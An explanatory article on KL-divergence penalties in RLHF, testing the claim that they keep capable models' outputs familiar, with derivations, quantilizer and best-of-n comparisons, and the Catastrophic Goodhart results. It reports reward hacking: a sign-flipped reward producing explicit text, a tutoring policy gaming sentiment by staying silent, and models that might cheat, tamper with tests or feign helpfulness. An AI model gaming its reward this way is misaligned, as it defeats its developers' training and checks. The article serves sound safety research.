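# KL regularization toward a pretrained model as a limit on how novel outputs become

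## The claim that a KL penalty keeps outputs familiar

KL regularization keeps a language model close to its starting model during reinforcement learning. Training rewards the model for outputs that score well and penalizes it for making outputs much likelier than they were under the starting model. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular restraint of its kind and a part of most implementations as of 2026.

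Engineers adopted the penalty to keep training stable. Some writers on AI risk suggest that it should also keep even a very capable model from arriving at strange and dangerous plans, because a model that stays close to a system trained to imitate human text should go on producing recognizably human outputs.

### How the penalty works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. This pretraining produces a pretrained model, or base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers often fine-tune this model, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples, such as answers people have written to sample requests.

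Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes a complete output, a scoring system gives it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a general term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are tokens.

No formula measures whether a summary is faithful or a reply helpful, so developers train a second model to supply the score. People compare outputs and pick the better one, and this reward model learns to predict their choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained theirs so that the difference between two summaries' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first. Using a reward model like this to train a policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its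 weakness is that the reward model is only a proxy for what people value. Labelers see a limited set of outputs, mostly from early versions of the policy, and the scores may mean little on other kinds of text. A policy trained to score highly can start to produce such text.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent the drift. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, and π₀(y) for the probability of the same output under a frozen reference model, usually the one from which the policy started. Then

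KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In other words, the divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of how much likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Two models that agree on everything have a divergence of zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only two replies, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 99% and the second 1%. A policy that gives each reply 50% has a divergence of 0.5·log(0.50/0.99) + 0.5·log(0.50/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always gives the second reply has a divergence of log 100, about 4.61 nats. If the reference model instead splits its probability evenly and the policy moves to 99% and 1%, the divergence is only 0.64 nats. The divergence is therefore much larger when the policy adopts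 a reply the reference model almost never gives than when it drops one the reference model often gives. It is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a reply that has zero probability under the reference model.

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The policy writes an output, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the difference, added up over the tokens, is the estimate. Training then maximizes

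E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

the average reward minus the divergence times a coefficient β. Put another way, each output y earns r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The coefficient sets the price of departure, and the price can be low. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their reward to have a variance of one over the original model's outputs, and for summaries of Reddit posts they set β to 0.03. At that rate, a policy that makes some summary a hundred times likelier gives up 0.14 of reward on it, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

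### What its designers wanted from it

The idea is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent neural network, an earlier type of sequence model, that they had trained on melodies but that produced wandering tunes. They added a reward for obeying rules of music theory and a KL penalty for departing from the original network, because they thought that hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted" and that data alone was not enough. Previous researchers had used the pretrained network only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning then overwrote. With the penalty, the network kept what it had learned from data, and its samples stayed varied. Listeners found the new melodies more pleasing than the old ones. The method also raised the share of valid molecules when the network wrote strings that encode chemical structures.

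Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI extended the penalty to a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human choices. They used it to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In one task, continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A policy trained without the penalty, on a reward for positive sentiment, produced ungrammatical strings that kept repeating "easily" and "instantly". With the penalty, the fiction continuations read as ordinary fiction, at a divergence of about 6 nats for descriptive ones and 10 for cheerful ones.

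Stiennon and colleagues kept two of these purposes, variety and protection of the reward model, but changed the reference to a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which follow general instructions, gives one purpose for the penalty, which is to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The reference was GPT-3 fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The penalty did not preserve everything the pretrained model could do. The InstructGPT models did worse on some public language benchmarks, so the team mixed pretraining updates into the training to recover the lost performance.

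The motive for the penalty narrowed over six years. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep what the network had learned from data. By 2022 the main aim was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines the two aims. In its account, the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be of reasonable quality.

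### From a training aid to a safety argument

The larger claim responds to a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* summarizes their view that current training methods give an AI a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behavior during training. On this view, the drives lead to catastrophe if the AI gets more power or inputs unlike those it trained on. The summary's author finds the worry real but less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

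In its strongest form, the argument is that a reward model is reliable on text similar to what people labeled, and the KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs in that range, so the policy seldom produces outputs whose reward is badly wrong. On this view, text in that range is also sound, because the pretrained model has learned human knowledge, reasoning and values from an enormous amount of writing, and reinforcement learning need only adjust it slightly. A policy that stays close to the pretrained model will therefore solve problems by methods that a person might have written down. A plan that no person would think of is so improbable under the reference model that no realistic reward would outweigh the penalty. This protection should also last as models improve, because the penalty for an alien output depends on the reference model and not on how capable the policy is.

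Different people hold different parts of this claim. The most developed theoretical case is *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). Its central result is that a policy trained with the penalty approximates a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak and his coauthors concluded that the penalty has a principled justification. Without it, the ideal policy puts all its probability on whichever outputs score highest. They count that as a defect even when the reward is perfect, because they think a language model should represent a whole distribution of texts.

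Paul Christiano, who co-authored both the Ziegler and the Stiennon papers, accepted much of the analysis but not the conclusion. Christiano felt that staying close to the original distribution was "more of a hack", and that it would be better in the long run to capture what people care about more accurately and optimize that, including variety in the reward if people want it. Christiano used the penalty for practical reasons: it keeps the policy exploring, and it slows the policy's movement enough for the reward model to keep up. Korbak, in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a collection of posts and comments, replied that grounding in web text might have value of its own, because web text is perhaps already roughly aligned with human preferences. If so, the task splits into learning the distribution of web text and learning how to warp it. Warping is the easier part, because the reward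 model then has to work only on text that resembles web text. Korbak added that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. Korbak offered all this as a possibility and did not test it.

Jacob Hilton expected almost any method of limiting the change in the policy to work, so long as training changes it only a little. He thought developers could remove the KL term if they tuned the training algorithm's own limit on the size of each step. Korbak found this plausible, and observed that such limits are implicit KL penalties anyway. When another participant pointed out that future systems will take many steps in an environment, where one does want the best action, Korbak traced the disagreement to what a language model is for. Closeness to human text may be worth having for its own sake in a conversational oracle, but it may be only a means to an end in a decision-maker. The principled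 defense of the KL penalty is therefore weakest for decision-makers, which most of the alarming scenarios involve.

In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues rely more heavily on closeness to the pretrained model as a safety property. They would like to use language models purely as predictors, and they fear that RLHF may turn a predictor into an agent. They argue that if Korbak's result holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to avoid this, because the trained model would still be the pretrained predictor, conditioned on something. They caution, however, that training for helpfulness might select for text by a very helpful AI, or equally for text by "an AI pretending to be helpful", since both earn the same reward. A reader's comment on the post tentatively suggests that the penalties used in practice may be much too weak for the Bayesian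 reading, so that training in effect shows the model each piece of evidence about fifty times.

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum post, comes closest to arguing that a KL penalty would keep a model's plans familiar. Its author had noticed that unexpected, high-scoring and unwanted solutions were very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and seemed rare in language models, and asked whether training methods that change the policy little might be part of the reason. In the post's example, a model has learned that carrying a grandmother out of a burning house by the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. The model will generally not blow up the house to get her out faster, even if that would score well, unless similar strategies have succeeded for it before. The post does not claim a guarantee, since lowering a tendency does not bring it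 to zero. It also grants that these methods hold steady the distribution of actions, while one would want to hold steady the distribution of outcomes.

One reply to the post argues that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences. According to the commenter, it suppresses gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs that naturally conclude it should cheat on the task. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but the way the penalty is computed makes it plausible. The penalty is a sum over tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so once a text has begun to argue for a bad idea, the sentences that follow may be ordinary continuations that add little to the penalty.

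### Five premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

1. *A small KL divergence means few unfamiliar outputs.* The divergence is an average. It can stay small while a few outputs are very strange, or while familiar sentences add up to an unfamiliar plan. How much strangeness fits inside the divergences that developers allow is partly a matter of calculation.

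2. *Errors in the reward do little harm near the reference model.* This is the usual rationale, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out: developers build the reward model from samples of the initial policy, so a policy that stays close keeps it accurate. An accident at OpenAI is a warning against taking this too far. While Ziegler and colleagues slept, a bug in their code reversed the sign of the reward and, by the same slip, the sign of the KL penalty, so that training sought the worst possible score while still holding the model near natural language. The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The text was fluent, and the authors called it "maximally bad output". A reversed reward is a far larger error than a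 reward model normally makes, but the penalty preserved the language and did nothing for the content.

3. *The reference model is trustworthy.* A bound on movement is only as good as the place from which the movement starts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic answer checks, contains a proof that closeness to the reference limits the change in the probability of reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting faults in the check. The total probability is small only if the reference model's own probability is small too. There is reason for doubt here even with a pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pretraining punishes a model for giving too little probability to what people write, and only indirectly for giving some to what nobody would write. Pretrained models consequently produce a certain amount of text that no human ever would.

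4. *Closeness is compatible with high capability.* *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the bind. Unless the reference policy is already good, holding the policy near it caps performance, and lowering β to lift the cap lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. Summarization offers some encouragement, because labelers preferred the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' larger model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. But the human authors were Reddit users summing up their own posts, and outdoing them is a long way from exceeding experts.

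5. *The penalty is in force in the training that builds capability.* Most RLHF still includes it. Lambert notes in lecture slides, however, that developers of reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through hard problems at length, often dropped the penalty so that the models would learn more. Regularization has been returning as models train with tools, but its target is now drift from the distribution that generated the training samples, and the reference model plays no part in it.

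## What a KL budget allows, by calculation

We can mostly calculate whether a small KL divergence keeps strange outputs rare. We start with the policy that perfect training on the penalized reward would produce, because it has an exact formula.

### The best policy under the penalty

Define a new distribution π* by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

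π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β·log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the training objective, π₀ cancels from the log ratios and leaves

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

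The formula is the Bayesian update that Korbak and coauthors describe, with π₀(y) as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood of the evidence, and Z as the normalizing constant. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, as if the same evidence had arrived 1/β times, so a smaller β makes the update stronger. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries, which is equivalent to seeing the evidence about 33 times. Korbak and coauthors concede that their account does not explain why, in real training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

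Under the formula, an output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. This gives almost no protection with language models, because the function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Every string of tokens is therefore possible, including the bad ones. An output's probability can also rise by any factor if its reward is high enough. Suppose the reference model writes one summary a million times less often than another. Under π* the two are equally likely once the rare one's reward is higher by β·ln(1,000,000), or 13.8β. With β at 0.03 and rewards scaled to a standard deviation of one, that difference is 0.41 standard deviations.

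If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). This is the simplest case of a result in Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. If the reference model succeeds on a prompt once in a million tries, setting β = 0.1 raises the odds by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the success rate reaches 2.2%. Halving β to 0.05 increases the factor to about 485 million and the success rate to 99.8%.

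The penalty does favor familiar successes over rare ones. Matrenok and colleagues point out that raising a success rate from near zero to 10% earns the same reward as raising it from 90% to 100%. But going from one in a million to 10% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.06 nats, while going from 90% to 100% requires only 0.11. A policy trained under the penalty will therefore tend to perfect what it can already do, which supports the view that the penalty keeps outputs familiar.

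Some newer objectives are designed to weaken this tendency. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Matrenok and colleagues proved that maximizing pass@k under a KL penalty is equivalent to ordinary training with a KL coefficient that varies by prompt. The coefficient grows on prompts the model already solves and shrinks to nearly β/k on prompts it almost always fails. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, their equation gives a success rate of 31% on the one-in-a-million prompt, compared with 2.2% under ordinary training.

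### How far a rare event can rise

Training runs usually stop short of the optimum, so a policy's actual KL divergence from the pretrained model is often a better guide than β. This divergence limits how likely any kind of output can have become.

Pick any set of outputs, for example all those that tamper with a test. Let p be the total probability of the set under the reference model and q its total probability under the policy. The divergence splits exactly into four parts:

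KL(π‖π₀) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·A + (1−q)·B.

Here A is the divergence between the two models' distributions inside the set, which measures how far the policy has reshuffled probability among its members, and B is the same quantity outside the set. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a limit that every policy within the budget must obey:

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ budget.

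A policy reaches this limit when A and B are both zero, meaning that it raises the probability of every output in the set by one factor and lowers the probability of every other output by another. The formula for π* gives this policy when the reward is one constant inside the set and a lower constant outside it, so training with such a reward pushes the policy toward the limit.

If an event has a reference probability of one in a million, a KL budget of 0.1 nat allows its probability to rise to about 1.2%. Raising it to 50% requires 6.2 nats, and making the event certain requires 13.8. The table gives the highest probability that an event can reach under four budgets for a whole output.

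| Probability under the reference model | 0.1 nat | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |

The ceiling on an event's probability after tuning falls slowly as the event becomes rarer under the pretrained model. The limit implies that this probability, q, is at most (budget + 0.69) / ln(1/p), where p is the event's probability under the pretrained model. With a budget of 10 nats, making the event a million times rarer, from one in a million to one in a trillion, only halves the ceiling.

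These budgets are realistic, since the fiction-writing policies of Ziegler and colleagues diverged from the reference model by about 6 and 10 nats. Their divergence came from changes in tone and style, so it does not mean that they had a 76% chance of doing something the reference model does once in a million outputs. The calculation shows only what the same budget would have allowed had the reward favored something else. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the reward at all, while very small but well-aimed changes could alter behavior substantially within a small budget.

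Small budgets do constrain a single output. At 0.1 nat, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can reach a probability of at most 1.2%. That is low for one reply, but a system that writes a million replies a day could produce the event up to 12,000 times a day on average, compared with once for the reference model.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, apply the same inequality to learning from lucky successes. They studied a training method that samples many solutions to a mathematics problem and teaches the model to prefer one that an automatic checker accepts. If a correct solution turns up only once in N attempts, raising its probability to η requires a KL divergence of roughly η·ln N nats, minus a correction of at most 0.69. Going from one success in 16 attempts to one in two requires about 0.73 nat. They regard the growth with N as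 a source of instability in training. It also means that developers who want a model to learn what it can barely do must allow a larger divergence.

Some work on safety training uses a simpler bound. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a policy with an average divergence of κ from the reference model can differ from it in its rate of harmful replies by at most √(κ/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses the looser bound √(2κ). At 0.1 nat, the two bounds allow increases of 22 and 45 percentage points, whereas the event limit allows a rate of at most 1.2% for something the reference model does once in a million times. At 2 nats, neither bound limits the rate, because both allow an increase of at least 100 points.

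These limits apply only where someone has measured the divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* states that a penalty computed in one context during training gives no bound for plain chat. Training can also move a model's parameters far in directions that hardly change its outputs on the training prompts. This adds almost nothing to the KL penalty but may change outputs a great deal on other kinds of prompts. Averaging over prompts also hides differences, since a mean of 0.1 nat can come from no change on 99 prompts out of 100 and a divergence of 10 nats on the last.

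### Whole outputs and single tokens

Training logs often give the divergence per token, but small per-token divergences add up over a long reply. At 0.02 nat per token, the tokens the policy picks are typically about 2% likelier than under the reference model, a change no reader would notice in a single word. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) includes the standard proof that the divergence between two models over a whole sequence equals the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence at each position. A 500-token reply at 0.02 nat per token therefore has a total divergence of 10 nats, which means it is typically about 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference model.

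Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, describe the divergence as the evidence available to an observer who reads an output and has to judge whether the policy or the reference model wrote it. The divergence is the amount of evidence for the policy that the observer can expect to get when the policy is the author. One token at 0.02 nat provides almost no evidence, but after 500 such tokens, the evidence typically favors the policy by odds of thousands to one.

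The per-token average also doesn't show where in a reply the policy diverges from the reference model. A total of 10 nats over a 500-token reply averages 0.02 nats per token however it is distributed. Spread evenly, those 10 nats slightly change the style throughout, but concentrated on one word they can change the reply itself, as when the policy writes "comply" where the reference model would have written "refuse".

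Cohen and colleagues trained a policy built on Mixtral to play a teacher talking with a simulated student, with a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They fixed a total KL budget for the conversation because a constant penalty had proved hard to tune. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and an empty reply gets a neutral score, which is a safe result. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little, since a model continuing a transcript full of silence already assigns high probability to more silence.

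Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversation and kept the total budget the same, which lowers the divergence per token. If the per-token figure were the right measure, the longer conversations should have looked closer to normal. Instead, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats. They advise developers to consider the total. By that measure, the budgets of long-running agents deserve attention, because a 100,000-token transcript at 0.0001 nats per token also reaches a total of 10 nats.

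### Averages and caps

The KL divergence is a weak guard against rare events because it averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). Averaging gives little weight to outputs that π rarely produces, and the logarithm shrinks large ratios. A cap on the ratio itself is a much stronger restriction. The best-known proposal built on a cap is the quantilizer, introduced by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by how well they score, then picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 10%. If the trusted distribution consists of human actions, the quantilizer is a compromise between acting like a person and maximizing the score.

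If the fraction is f, each action in the top slice becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and the probability of every other action drops to zero. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/f. Carey (2019) proves this in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, with a correction for actions on the boundary of the slice. Expected harm, including harm that nobody thought to measure, is therefore at most 1/f times what it was under the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most ten, and choosing from the top 1% by at most a hundred. Taylor also showed that no other policy with this guarantee does better on the score.

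A quantilizer's divergence from its trusted distribution is exactly ln(1/f), so it can be compared directly with a KL budget. Choosing from the top one part in 22,026 gives a divergence of 10 nats. Under that quantilizer, an event with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to at most 2.2%. Another policy with the same divergence can raise it to 76%. This makes the event about 760,000 times likelier, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 13.5 for the 76% of outputs where the event occurs. The other 24% have become less likely than they were, which lowers the average slightly. Capping the ratio at e^10 therefore keeps the divergence at or below 10 nats, but limiting the divergence to 10 nats does not cap the ratio. Penalties based on the Rényi or chi-squared divergence, which give large ratios more weight, fall between a KL penalty and a ratio cap.

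The KL penalty caps how much likelier an output can become when the reward has a limited range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and no output can become more than e^(1/β) times likelier under π*. With β = 0.1, a pass-or-fail reward therefore raises the probability of the one-in-a-million success to only 2.2%, the same figure as for the quantilizer. A learned reward model usually has no fixed maximum, so the increase in likelihood has no fixed maximum either.

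A quantilizer's guarantee caps harm at a multiple of the harm in the trusted distribution, so it gives little protection if f is small and that distribution already contains something catastrophic at a rate of one in a million. MIRI's summary also reports that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. This is because the caps multiply, as they do with tokens. An agent that picks from the top tenth at each of ten successive decisions may make some sequence of choices 10 billion times more likely, although each decision obeys a cap of ten.

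Carey found that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the unmeasured part of an action's value. If that part could be unboundedly good as well as unboundedly bad, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a car that should climb to a finish line earned points for being far to the right. The agents that maximized the faulty score all got high scores and played badly. The quantilizers did better than these agents. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human play was clearly better in one game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The quantilizers were networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the policy that the theorem describes.

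Best-of-n sampling is closely related to quantilization, and developers use it widely. The reference model writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one wins. Its divergence has a convenient formula:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

We can derive it by replacing each output's score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the reference model's outputs. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over that density, which is ln n − (n−1)/n. A thousand samples correspond to about 6 nats, and 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues use the formula to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

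*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best-of-n formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence. Earlier papers had wrongly treated it as exact. For example, if a model can produce only two outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nat), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws, as is normal for long text.

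A KL of 10 nats is comparable to having the reference model write 60,000 drafts and keeping the best. A one-in-a-million draft would appear among them only about 6% of the time, so best-of-60,000 cannot produce one more often than that. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way because it can learn from a rare success and repeat it, so a policy with the same 10 nats can produce such a draft 76% of the time. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimized.

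### Improbable outputs and new ones

A novel output can be one that nobody has ever produced, or one that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The KL penalty concerns only the second kind of novelty, and an output can easily have one kind without the other.

If each token a model writes multiplies the probability of the text by about one half, a 500-token text has a probability of roughly 1 in 10^150. The model will almost certainly never write that text again, and almost certainly nobody has written it before. Yet a policy identical to the reference model writes such texts all the time, at a KL divergence of zero. The penalty depends on how much likelier an output has become than under the reference model, not on whether anyone has written it before. A proof, plot or plan that nobody has thought of may therefore be a typical sample from the reference model.

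Conversely, a policy can incur a very large KL penalty for producing familiar text. If it answered every question with the first lines of the Lord's Prayer, the text would be some of the most familiar in English, but the penalty would be very large because the reference model almost never answers questions that way. The silent teacher is a milder case. An empty reply is hardly novel, but giving one habitually used most of the policy's KL budget.

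For the safety claim, the interesting cases are outputs that are new as a whole but made of ordinary parts. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and at each step the reference model is equally likely to choose either of two sensible continuations, only one of which fits the plan. The reference model follows the whole plan about once in a million attempts. A policy that always follows it has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nat, at each step and 13.9 nats in total. A policy that follows it half the time has a total KL of about 6.2 nats. Somebody who checked the steps one by one would see only choices that the reference model makes half the time. If the plan took 2,000 tokens to write out, the policy that always follows it would average only 0.007 nat per token. These figures do not depend on whether the finished plan is harmless or whether anybody has seen one like it.

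The KL divergence falls further when early steps make later ones more likely. Suppose the reference model opens with a certain unusual commitment once in a thousand times, and after this opening each of the twenty steps has a probability of 90%. Always opening that way contributes 6.9 nats, and always taking the twenty steps adds 2.1 in total. The example of the teacher's silence had the same pattern of one large term and many small ones.

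The KL penalty is strongest against outputs that are improbable at every token, such as gibberish. Suppose the reference model has only a 5% chance of picking a badly out-of-place token at each position, whatever came before. A policy that always wrote 500 such tokens in a row would have a KL of at least about 1,500 nats, and a budget of 10 nats limits all such strings together to at most about one output in 140. The penalty is also large for tasks that need a long run of separately improbable actions, since the KL grows with the length of the task.

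## Proofs and tests on rare, extreme reward errors

A KL budget limits how often a policy can produce an unusual output, but not how much reward that output earns. If a reward model occasionally overrates an output by an enormous amount, a policy can greatly raise its average score by producing such outputs now and then. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that errors of this kind can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

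### Why extreme errors cost so little

Let the proxy reward be U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The important property of X is how quickly large errors become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x. Student's t and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and is classed as light-tailed.

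Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed reference distribution with a finite mean. However high a target one picks for the mean, and however small a KL divergence, some other distribution reaches the target within that divergence. The proof constructs it. Take a reference distribution with a mean of zero, choose a threshold t, and raise the total probability of exceeding t to c/t, where c is a constant. Every value above t becomes likelier by the same factor, and the values below t all become slightly less likely. Because the values above t average more than t, the mean rises by at least about c. If P(t) is the reference probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

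(c/t) · ln(1/P(t)).

For a heavy tail, ln(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold t rises. For an exponential tail, with P(t) = e^(−at), the divergence stays at about a·c nats however high the threshold is. For a normal tail, it grows with t.

Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom makes a convenient example. It is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1.73, and its tail falls off as 1/t³. With c = 10, the construction gives these figures:

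| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy's probability of exceeding t | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

The mean rises by 15, more than c, because values above t average 1.5t in this distribution. In the last row, the extreme errors are 91 billion times likelier than under the reference model, yet the policy behaves almost exactly like that model on 9,999 outputs out of 10,000. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the mean by only 0.12, and a rise of 15 would take 37.5 nats. With the original distribution, raising the probability of exceeding t to 1/t^0.8 makes the mean grow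 without limit as t increases, while the divergence still goes to zero.

The formula for the best policy under the penalty fails for the same reason. Its normalizing constant Z is the reference model's average of exp(U/β). When U has a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite however large the penalty coefficient β is, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A text's reward depends only on the finished text, and adding a given token to a text always has the same result, so any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some policy. The proof multiplies the probability of every text with a reward above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. This kind of policy reaches the limit on rare events exactly, so its divergence over whole texts equals the divergence between the two reward distributions, which Theorem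 1 shows can be arbitrarily small.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true value is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. The policy in the last row of the table therefore has a much higher reward than the reference model but about the same true value, so "catastrophic" here means that the training was wasted, not that the policy does great harm. The limit on harm depends on true value having a light tail on the bad side too. If the harm from a few of the reference model's rarest outputs were heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 would apply to the harm, and a policy with a tiny divergence could cause any amount of it on average.

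### When the errors are mild

Theorem 4 is the paper's positive result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β falls toward zero. The reason is easiest to see when both are normal. The best policy weights each output by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the policy selects for true value as strongly as it would if there were no errors. If V has a standard deviation of σ, its average rises by σ²/β, whatever the size of the errors. The errors do account for part of the reward gain and part of the KL divergence, and that part is half of each when X varies as much as V.

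In this theorem, true value improves as the KL penalty weakens, so the penalty contributes little to safety. Training stays safe in this case because of the shape of the errors. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

The same division between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors appears without a KL penalty, when one keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. They proved that average true value then grows without limit if true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent with a sufficiently light tail. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a lighter tail, the average returns to where it started. They also simulated best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the winner kept rising. With log-normal or Student's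 t errors, it rose at first, but in five cases out of six it began to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure. They proved that the tail of the gap between the two determines whether optimizing the measure too far is useless or harmful.

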